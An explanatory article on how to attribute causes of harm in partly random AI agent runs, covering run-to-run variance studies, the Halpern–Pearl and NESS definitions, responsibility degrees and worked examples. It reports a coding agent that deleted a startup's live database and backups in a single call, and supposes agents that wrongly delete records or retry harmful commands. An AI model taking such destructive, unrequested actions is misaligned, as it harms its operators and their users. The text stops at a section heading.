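# Deciding which harms an AI agent's decisions caused when its runs are partly random

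## What is being asked when an AI run ends in harm?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, maintain servers and answer customers. The model picks its words partly at random, and the tools and people it deals with do not always respond the same way, so an agent that starts twice from the same instructions may finish the job in one run and do damage in the other. Causal attribution means deciding, after a run has gone wrong, which step, agent or party caused the harm. Engineers do it to repair their systems, incident investigators to prevent a repeat, and courts to settle who owes compensation. Most of the theory they can use comes from philosophy, statistics and law, and is much older than AI agents.

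In April 2026 a coding agent was working on a routine task for PocketOS, a startup with a rental management platform. PC Gamer reported that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It then deleted the live database and the backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway eventually helped PocketOS recover. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, the outage lasted 30 hours and the harm came from the agent's own decision. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, put more weight on the systems around the model. Railway let one call erase a storage volume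 without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and the access tokens had permissions broad enough to reach production from staging. The two accounts of the cause are compatible, but they suggest different fixes and place the blame differently.

### Runs and the chance in them

The record of one execution is a trajectory, or run: the agent's actions and the observations it received, in order, up to an outcome. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

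τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the state the agent starts from (its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the messages so far), aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the tool's output, and y is a score for the outcome. The policy is the rule, usually random, that the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. The environment is everything that responds to those actions, including files, websites and customers. A rollout is one pass of the policy through the environment, and each rollout produces one trajectory.

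An AI agent's runs are partly random because its language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature 0 because, as Shah notes, servers round numbers in their arithmetic and the rounding depends on how many requests they process together.

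In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs on a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran three models in two scaffolds (the code that connects a model to its tools) at two temperature settings, ten times each, for 60,000 runs in all. The score from a single pass over the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes, and setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

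Even a few points of variation can reflect a lot of randomness in individual tasks, because averaging over 500 tasks hides most of it. If every task were an independent toss of a fair coin, the average would still have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points. Repeated attempts at the same task show this randomness more directly. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time, so the same agent, starting from the same point, both succeeded and failed on 37.4% of tasks. The stronger Devstral-2 was more consistent, with mixed results on about 27%. More capable agents may be more consistent still, but Bjarnason and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights.

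Tools and the rest of the environment also add randomness. A connection may time out, or a search may return different results an hour later. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, isolated this randomness by removing the model. They ran a fixed script in a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each of 24 saved states five times. At a failure rate of 5%, the five copies did not all match in 17 of the 24 states, and at 20%, in 22. The copies started from the same saved state, but that state did not include the position of the random-number generator that determined the failures.

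The agent under study also faces randomness from other people and agents. A customer may phrase the same request in different ways, and an agent in a team receives messages sampled from another model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, used a fresh simulated user, agent and environment in each full rerun. Across three reruns, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for one model and 0.70 for another. These figures combine every source of randomness and, again, average over many tasks.

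### Tendency, cause, blame and payment

People who ask what caused a harm may want to know what tends to cause harms of that kind, or what caused this particular one. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, which lawyers call general causation, and then that it had caused theirs, which lawyers call specific causation. Pfizer won the case. The court was willing to consider general causation only for the 80 mg dose, and in the two test cases held that the women could not establish specific causation.

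The question about the individual case is harder, and more data does not necessarily make it easier. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs to forecast her chance of diabetes with it and without it, and good data on enough similar patients can supply both forecasts. A woman who took the drug and fell ill already knows both of those facts, but as Dawid and Musio point out, she does not know how they are related. Evaluators of AI agents are in the same position. They can learn from a thousand runs how often a skipped backup ends in lost data, and they may still not know whether the skipped backup caused last Tuesday's loss.

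*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats prevention as the main goal of incident analysis, and distinguishes reconstructing a single event from searching for patterns across many. Prevention does not always require reconstruction, since a company can make backups compulsory without settling what caused a particular data loss. But there may be only one event to learn from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes incidents as the end of multistep causal pathways that start in the design of the system, its surroundings and the demands of the task, and tracing such a pathway means asking about one run.

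Blame is a separate matter because it depends on what somebody knew. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start from causation, which is usually all or nothing, and add responsibility and blame, which come in degrees. A voter on the winning side bears less responsibility for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 result. The degree of blame is roughly the responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what they believe at the time. An engineer who had good reason to think the backups were on another server may have helped to cause a loss but deserve little blame for it.

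Who must pay for a harm is a legal question, and the law has its own rules on proof and duty. Courts often begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, call it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases (claims for civil wrongs). An employer who is not to blame may still owe compensation for an employee's mistake.

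All of this assumes that somebody has the facts right. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent on a production company's server had deleted the whole second series of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) recounts that the broadcaster's programme director denied this and pointed to a failed backup. The broadcaster's investigation found that human error had deleted the show, with no AI involved. If both statements are right, the edited series was lost because someone deleted it by mistake and the backup had also failed, and the producers had to cut it again from the raw footage. With a working backup, they could have restored the series in a few minutes, and the failed backup would have done no harm if nobody had deleted the series.

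### A run with two errors

An example with the same structure, in which one agent makes both mistakes, can be calculated by hand. A maintenance agent works in three steps. At step 1 it should back up a server's files, but with probability 0.3 it skips the backup. At step 2 it should delete a folder of temporary files, but with probability 0.3 it deletes the wrong folder, whether or not it made the backup. At step 3 it writes a report. The data are permanently lost only if the agent makes both errors, as it did in the recorded run.

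| Point in the recorded run | Probability of permanent loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | |
| After step 1 (backup skipped) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| After step 2 (wrong folder deleted) | 1 | 0.70 |
| After step 3 (report written) | 1 | 0 |

Shah tested *Causal Agent Replay* on an artificial failure of this kind, where the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The chance of a bad outcome at the start was the same, 0.09.

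### Equations, noise terms and counterfactuals

A transcript of the run records what the agent did but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore argue that nobody can tell from reading a transcript alone whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. According to a catalogue of agent failures they cite, poor verification, one of the supposed faults, was also frequent in runs that succeeded.

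Working out what would have happened otherwise requires a model of how the steps depend on one another. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term representing unobserved random input. Halpern and Hitchcock use the example of a forest fire. Let Lightning be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, and let Match be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if not. If either is enough to start a fire, then Fire = max(Lightning, Match). If a fire takes both, then Fire = min(Lightning, Match). The equals sign works like assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and keeps the other equations unchanged. For example, stopping the arsonist means setting Match to 0. If lightning strikes and either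 cause is enough, the forest still burns.

The maintenance run is like the fire that takes both:

Skip = 1 if U₁ < 0.3, otherwise 0

Delete = 1 if U₂ < 0.3, otherwise 0

Loss = min(Skip, Delete)

U₁ and U₂ are the noise terms, two independent random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Nobody observes them, but the recorded run shows that both were below 0.3. (The report also has a noise term, but it doesn't affect the loss.) Once all the noise terms are fixed, the equations yield exactly one run. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) builds the same kind of model for several agents acting together, with separate noise terms for each agent's actions, each agent's observations and changes in the environment. The noise terms then account for all the randomness in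 a run, whether it comes from models, tools or other agents.

Noise terms let an evaluator distinguish how often harm would follow if an earlier decision were changed from whether the change would have avoided the harm in this run. Suppose someone suspects the wording of the agent's log entry at step 1, which in fact affects nothing. To estimate how often harm would follow with different wording, the evaluator rewrites the entry, leaves the backup skipped, and lets the agent carry on many times with fresh randomness. Data are lost in 30% of the continuations. Because the real run ended in loss, this result makes the new wording seem to prevent seven losses in ten, even though it has no effect. To test whether the new wording would have avoided the loss in this run, the evaluator rewrites the entry but keeps U₂ at its original value, below 0.3. The agent deletes the wrong folder again, so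 the data are still lost.

A counterfactual here is a statement about how this particular run would have gone, so it keeps the run's random draws fixed. The 30% describes runs in general after a skipped backup. If the agent takes the backup, both calculations give zero, because there is no permanent loss whatever the value of U₂. But probabilities alone do not generally determine a counterfactual. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that probabilities give the distribution of what might follow a different action, but not what would have followed on this occasion, and that several sets of equations can match the same probabilities yet imply different counterfactuals.

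Somebody also has to choose the variables. Halpern and Hitchcock regard this choice as partly subjective, but the equations as objective once the variables are chosen. They write that after a serious road accident, a traffic engineer may name the design of the road as the cause, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup, and that each answer is reasonable. Crane's complaint about Railway is partly a request to include more variables. The maintenance model has no variable for the manager who gave the agent permission to delete folders, so no analysis of that model can identify the permission as a cause.

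### Equal errors, unequal jumps

The two errors are equal under the but-for test, because avoiding either the skipped backup or the wrong deletion would have prevented the permanent loss. (The formal definition of an actual cause refines this test for harder cases.) But the probability of loss rose by 0.21 at the skipped backup and by 0.70 at the deletion. If each step's causal weight is how much it raised that probability, the deletion gets more than three times the weight of the skipped backup, even though the two errors were equally likely and equally necessary for the loss.

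Psychologists have found the same conflict in people's judgements. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, note that on a simple counterfactual analysis every event in a causal chain is equally a cause, whereas in Barbara Spellman's 1997 model an event's causal credit depends on how much it changes the probability of the outcome. In their experiment, 41 people judged teams of three athletes who competed in turn and needed 15 points between them. Participants blamed the last athlete less for the same score when the team was already certain to fail, as Spellman's model predicts. But even then they blamed the athlete more for a bad score than for a good one, which the model cannot explain. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also mention a difficult case from earlier research, in which a victim swallows poison that makes death certain and then dies in a car crash. People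 name the crash as the cause, although it did not raise the probability of death.

Timing may influence such judgements. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, found that when two people perform the same action one after the other, subjects tend to call the later person the cause. The tendency almost vanished when only the earlier person had broken a norm, even a norm with no connection to the effect. An investigator may see the deletion as the real cause partly because it came last.

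The size of each jump also depends on the order of the steps. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes an experiment in which Joe wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right. The experimenters varied the odds in each box. If each winning colour has a chance of 0.3 and Joe starts with the left box, his chance of winning rises from 0.09 to 0.30 after the first winning draw and to 1 after the second, just as the agent's chance of losing the data did. If he starts with the right box, the larger jump comes from the left one, although nothing about either box has changed. The two jumps are also equal if one divides the probabilities instead of subtracting them, because each draw multiplies the probability by ten thirds. So anyone who uses these numbers to give the deletion the larger share needs a reason for subtracting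 the probabilities and a reason for letting the order of the steps count.

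## When is a decision an actual cause on the Halpern–Pearl account?

The but-for test works on the maintenance run because each error was necessary for the loss. It fails when something else would have done the same harm. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore does not count as a cause under the but-for test, although she plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, because one process produces the outcome before another can.

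Suppose two AI agents, a clean-up agent and a migration agent, work on the same server, and each has wrongly concluded that a table of customer records is obsolete. The clean-up agent deletes the table at 2:00. The migration agent sends its own delete command at 2:01 and gets an error, because the table no longer exists. Neither command passes the but-for test, because the company would still have lost the table, at most a minute later, if only one of them had been sent.

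The test also fails under overdetermination, where two sufficient causes both take full effect. In the forest fire where either lightning or a match is enough, the test finds no cause if both occur.

### The three conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes their account as still the most influential.

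In the 2015 version, M is a structural causal model and u is a full set of noise terms, so that M and u together fix one run. X stands for one or more variables in the model, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the run, ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ

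AC2: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some alternative values x′ and some set W of other variables, where w are the values that W actually had

AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 requires that the cause have no unnecessary parts. Otherwise, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. AC2 is the but-for test, except that the investigator may freeze other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate, which stops a backup process from taking over. The set of frozen variables, W, is the contingency. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause involving only one variable is an actual cause.

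The rock example needs five variables. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether it shatters:

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

In the actual run both throw, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's doesn't, and the bottle shatters. If we set ST to 0 and freeze BH at its actual value of 0, then SH is 0, BS is max(0, 0) = 0, and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we instead set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we freeze at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

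In the example of the two agents, the investigator removes the clean-up agent's command and holds fixed the fact that the migration agent's command deleted nothing. The table then survives, so the clean-up agent's command caused the loss. This only works because the model has a variable for whether the migration agent's command succeeded. Halpern and Hitchcock stress that a verdict in a case of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which process produced the outcome, which might be the side on which the bullet entered the body in a shooting and is the error message in the log here.

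The frozen world may seem strange, because in it Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that freezing variables looks ad hoc at first, but argues that it is useful for other purposes too. For example, if gender affects loan repayment through both salary and reliability, freezing reliability isolates the effect through salary.

### How the three versions differ

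The 2001 and 2005 versions let the investigator give the variables in W values they never had, for instance by supposing that Billy did not throw. Without a further condition, this freedom would make Billy's throw a cause too. Both versions therefore require that the outcome still occur under the contingency when the candidate cause has its actual value, even if other variables return to their actual values.

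The 2001 condition was too weak. In a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it lets the investigator suppose that B shot and C didn't. The 2005 version requires the death to occur even when only some of those suppositions are made. If the investigator supposes only that C didn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause. The 2015 version does not allow the supposition that B shot.

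Even the 2005 version gives odd results. If 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another, only the 17 are causes of the victory. Add a third candidate who gets no votes, and the two who voted for the loser also become causes of the victory. Allowing only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values prevents this. This restriction also changes how the definition treats overdetermination, as another of Halpern's examples shows. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

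| Amount needed to kill the fish | Causes, 2001 and 2005 versions | Causes, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B, each separately | A and B, each separately |
| 80 kg | A; also B, if A could have dumped 50 kg instead | A |
| 50 kg | A and B, each separately | A and B only as a pair |

In the last row, Halpern describes each company as part of a cause, and he thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. He also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both older versions, so the 2015 version is the strictest of the three. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version, which is also the one meant below unless another is named.

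### The maintenance run

Each error is a but-for cause of the loss, so it meets AC2 without a contingency and is an actual cause on its own. The pair is not a further cause, because AC3 excludes a set when one of its members is enough. Neither the report at step 3 nor the wording of the log entry is a cause.

The definition assumes that the investigator knows the values of the noise terms. Here the investigator only needs to know that both were below 0.3, because every such pair of values gives the same result. The probabilities don't affect the result. If the agent deleted the wrong folder only once in a thousand runs, the deletion and the skipped backup would still both be causes, and equally so. The next section covers versions of the definition that use probabilities.

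Chockler and Halpern add degrees by counting how far the actual situation is from one in which the candidate would have been decisive. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote each winning voter has a degree of 1, and in a 1001–0 vote each has 1/501.

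Both errors in the maintenance run have a degree of 1, because k is 0 for each, so this measure does not reproduce the unequal jumps of 0.21 and 0.70. If either error alone had been enough to lose the data, each would have had a degree of 1/2. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, so nobody can use them directly as shares of a bill, which is what Shapley values are designed for.

### How hard it is to check

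Finding the right variables to freeze can take a very long search. If a model has 50 variables besides the outcome, an investigator testing whether one of them is a cause could freeze any of 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, sets of the others. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed choice of variables to freeze and alternative value, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case.

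His proof turns the satisfiability problem, which is famously hard, into a question about causes. For any logical formula, he builds a model in which the formula's variables are all actually false. Turning on a master switch makes them all true, except those the investigator freezes at false. The outcome changes only if the switch is on and the formula is true. The switch's being off is therefore a cause of the outcome exactly when some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula.

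If a cause may consist of several events, the investigator must also show that no smaller subset of those events would be enough. The problem is then D₁ᴾ-complete, which puts it in a somewhat harder class. The same problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the 2001 version of the definition and D₂ᴾ-complete under the 2005 version. Computer scientists believe that these two classes are harder still, because even checking a proposed contingency can require a long search. These results concern the worst case, and an investigator can check a model as small as the maintenance run by hand in seconds.

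### When later decisions respond to earlier ones

An AI agent's decisions depend on what has happened so far, which creates a problem that does not arise with rocks or lightning. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this problem with two stories about poison.

In the first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If he had held back at the first chance, he would have poisoned the water at the second, so saving the victim means controlling both decisions. A but-for test that allows sets of events therefore counts both the first poisoning and the later decision not to poison as parts of the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues find including the second decision counterintuitive. The Halpern–Pearl definition does better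 because it lets the investigator hold that decision fixed and find that the first poisoning alone was the cause. An AI agent that repeats a harmful command until it succeeds has the same structure.

In the second story, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in the wine. An assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, both choices are causes of the death. The bodyguard's choice counts because the definition lets us hold the poison fixed in the wine, and moving the antidote there would then have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the result, since the assassin would have switched drinks. A security agent that can protect only one of two servers while an attacker watches is in the same position.

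Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two requirements to prevent such verdicts. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the decision-maker has the same information at that point in the real run and in the imagined run that avoids the outcome. The second decision of the assassin with two chances fails this test, because he saw poisoned water in the real run but sees clean water in the imagined one. Second, AC3 must also apply to the contingency, so that no smaller combination of cause and contingency may suffice. This excludes the bodyguard's choice, which counts as a cause only if the assassin's choice stays frozen, whereas the assassin's choice needs no contingency.

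The new definition satisfies both requirements. It starts with a but-for cause, which may be a set of actions, and alternative actions that would have avoided the outcome. It then divides the set into the cause, which contains the actions whose decision-makers have the same information in the imagined run as in the actual one, and the contingency, which contains the rest. In the first story the cause is the first poisoning, and in the second it is the assassin's choice alone. Both errors in the maintenance run remain causes, because changing either one does not change what the agent knew when it made that error.

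The information test is strict for an agent that reads its whole transcript at every step. Suppose again that either maintenance error alone would have lost the data, so avoiding the loss means changing both steps. Once the agent makes the backup, its transcript at step 2 is different, so the test moves the wrong deletion into the contingency and leaves the skipped backup as the only cause. This is strange because the agent was just as likely to delete the wrong folder either way. Triantafyllou and colleagues define an agent's information as what it uses to decide, so an investigator could answer that this agent ignored the backup entry when it chose the folder. That would be hard to establish for a language model.

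The new definition also no longer identifies Suzy's throw alone as the cause of the broken bottle. Only actions can be causes or contingencies under this definition, so an investigator cannot hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed. If neither Suzy nor Billy watches the other, the cause is the two throws together.

Triantafyllou and colleagues used the card game Goofspiel to see how often the definitions diverge. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, one prize card is turned up, all players bid a card at the same time, and the highest bid wins the value of the prize. In the version they used, two teams of two add their bids together. The two agents under study formed one team and followed fixed rules, while their opponents played partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents did not win and searched for changes to up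 to four actions that would have made the agents win.

When N is 6, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of those games, the Halpern–Pearl definition placed two or more of these actions in a cause even though the player's information would have been different. The but-for definition did so with three or more actions. Most games had at least 13 causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition, and four or more of these failed the minimality requirement.

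When the researchers corrected the violations, the largest change in the agents' degrees of responsibility in any game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how they calculated responsibility. These figures add both agents' changes, so they can exceed 100%. They are maximums and don't show what usually happens. When the researchers corrected only for minimality, for example, the Chockler–Halpern degree changed in just one of the 250 games.

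Triantafyllou and colleagues found another fault in the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility, which is that a more determined assassin gets a lower degree for the same act. If the assassin with two chances had a policy of poisoning the water only at the first, his degree is 1. If he would also have used the second chance, it falls to 1/2, because the test now has to control a second decision. Their own measure does not lower an agent's degree when the contingency includes that agent's own actions, so the assassin's degree is 1 in both cases.

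### The choice of variables

A more general objection is that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy, and the cause is both throws together. Suzy's degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, also changes, from 1/2 in that model to 1 in the five-variable model. It returns to 1/2 if the modeller rules out worlds in which Billy's accurate throw misses.

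Halpern shows that adding one variable to a model can change which events count as causes. In one example, either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, and the two together are the cause. Adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" makes lightning a cause by itself, while the match is no longer even part of one. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) finds a similar effect in the diagrams that engineers use to trace how component failures combine. Under the original definition, adding a variable that merely combined two existing ones removed an actual cause, although the two models were logically equivalent.

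Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that the answer to whether one event caused another can alternate between yes and no indefinitely as the modeller adds variables, even if the relations among the existing variables stay the same. He argues that in the troublesome examples, the small model fits two different stories that people judge differently, and the extra variables record which story is true. He also proves that, under suitable assumptions about which events are normal, adding a variable can change the answer from yes to no but never back to yes.

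This is a good defence when there is evidence for the extra variable. The error message justifies including a variable for whether the migration agent's command succeeded, and a court could ask the arsonist's lawyer for equally good evidence about how the fire started. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether the verdict stops changing as more variables are added to the model. If it doesn't, the other side's lawyer has good grounds to challenge the model.

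### Normality

The 2014 result depends on assumptions about normality, which must come from outside the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock use another bodyguard example to explain why such assumptions seem necessary. An assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee, the bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Either no poison or an antidote is enough for survival, and both conditions held, so the equations are the same as in the fire example, where either lightning or a match is enough. People readily name lightning as a cause of the fire but do not think the antidote saved the victim, and a definition that uses only the equations cannot separate the two cases.

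Their remedy is to rank possible courses of events by how normal they are, and to accept a contingency only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. The antidote would matter only in a world where the coffee is poisoned, which is abnormal, so the antidote should not count as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this lets a modeller defeat any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative.

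Even their own example depends on a detail of the ranking. They give coffee with only poison the same rank as coffee with only antidote. Under their rule, the world with only poison is then normal enough to consider, so the antidote remains a cause, contrary to the verdict they report. Halpern's 2015 paper instead treats the two worlds as incomparable, which rules out the antidote as a cause.

In response to the worry that rankings are arbitrary, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a modeller can cite sources for norms, such as frequency, law, moral rules and the proper working of a machine. They describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a university department let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to. Participants were more likely to name the professor's taking a pen as a cause than the assistant's. A company's written rules for its agents could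 also be a source of norms, provided they existed before the incident.

Such rules matter for the maintenance run because skipping a backup is an omission, and people disagree about whether omissions are causes. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013), a neighbour fails to water a homeowner's flowers during hot, dry weather, and the flowers die. Some philosophers count only the weather as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people can agree on the equations and still disagree about causes because they have different ideas of what is normal. They also use normality to grade causes, so one can be more of a cause than another. The skipped backup is a strong candidate for a cause if the company required a backup before every deletion, but the normality ranking might exclude it if agents there almost never made backups.

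Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, distinguish more sharply between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. They never count doing nothing as an actual cause, and they treat failing to prevent a harm separately, as strategic responsibility. On their approach, only the deletion would have caused the loss, and not making a backup would be a failure to prevent it.

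### Causes as necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates this into structural equations. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields it whatever values the other variables take. C = c is a direct cause of E = e if there are actual facts W = w that are sufficient for E = e together with C = c but not alone. C = c is also a cause of E = e if a chain of direct causes connects them.

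In the maintenance run, the two errors are sufficient for the loss together but not alone, so each is a cause. When either lightning or a match is sufficient by itself, each is a full cause rather than part of one.

The NESS account's use of chains leads to a result that Beckers considers unacceptable. Suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Because Suzy does not throw, her rock does not hit the bottle, so the bottle is still intact when Billy's rock hits it and shatters it. Each link in this chain is a direct cause, so on the NESS account Suzy's not throwing caused the bottle to shatter.

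He adds a counterfactual condition about the path of variables along which an event causes an outcome. The event counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any path made up of some of its variables. When Suzy throws, the path runs through whether her rock hits. If she had not thrown, the path would have included a new variable, whether Billy's rock hits, so her throw is a cause. When she does not throw, the path runs through both variables. If she had thrown, the bottle would have shattered along a path through the first variable alone, which is part of the original path, so her not throwing is not a cause.

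This condition gives the answer that Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted for the bodyguard and the watching assassin, without any test of information. The antidote in the water and the poison in the wine are together sufficient for death. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the antidote in the wine and the poison in the water would have been sufficient in the same way. His choice therefore makes no difference to whether death occurs or to the route by which it occurs.

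The table compares the definitions on five of the cases, assuming that the throwers and the companies act without seeing one another.

| Case | But-for test, single events | Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | Triantafyllou and colleagues | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance run | Each error | Each error | Each error | Each error |
| Rocks, Suzy's first | Neither throw | Suzy's throw | Both throws together | Suzy's throw |
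| Polluted river, 50 kg enough | Neither company | Both companies together | Both companies together | Each company |
| Assassin with two chances | Neither decision | First poisoning | First poisoning | First poisoning |
| Bodyguard and watching assassin | Assassin's choice | Each one's choice | Assassin's choice | Assassin's choice |

Beckers's definition has the best record here, but it uses only the equations, so it cannot distinguish the unnecessary antidote from the lightning. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. According to *Counterfactual Spaces*, new proposals and counterexamples are still appearing, and some authors have stopped looking for a single definition, arguing that there are several kinds of actual causation.

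## How can the definition allow for chance?

The definitions compared above mostly assume that the equations and noise terms determine every step. This assumption causes no problem in the maintenance run, because a backup would have saved the data whatever happened later. But suppose that one backup in ten is unreadable. The agent again skips the backup, deletes the wrong folder and loses the data. The deletion is still a but-for cause of the loss. The skipped backup is harder to judge, because a backup would probably have worked but might not have, and nobody can test a backup that the agent never made.

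Pearl and Halpern handle chance by putting all of it in the noise terms and keeping the deterministic definition. Barbero's *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* and Beckers's *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) let an equation have several possible results. A 2017 paper by Luke Fenton-Glynn requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect.

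### Chance in the noise terms

On the first approach, a noise term settles whether the backup would have been readable. The investigator applies the deterministic definition to every set of noise terms that fits the evidence, and adds up the probability of those in which the candidate was a cause. Let E be the sets of noise terms that fit the evidence and A those in which x was an actual cause of y. Then

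P(x caused y | evidence) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The skipped backup caused the loss with probability 0.9, and the deletion caused it with probability 1. If backups always work, both probabilities are 1.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* treats causation as all or nothing and uses probability to describe what the investigator doesn't know. It illustrates this with a story used by Pearl. A traveller in the desert has two enemies. One puts cyanide in his canteen, and the other, unaware of the poison, shoots the canteen and empties it. The traveller dies, either of cyanide because he drank before the shot or of thirst because he found the canteen empty. If the two are equally likely, each enemy caused the death with probability 0.5. If a toxicology report then finds cyanide, the probability becomes 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the shooter.

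Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) object in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* that this approach limits what one can say about systems whose own actions are partly random. A more basic objection is that the figure of 0.9 depends on the assumption that the missing backup definitely would have worked or definitely would not have, and that we just don't know which.

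### Is there a fact about the missing backup?

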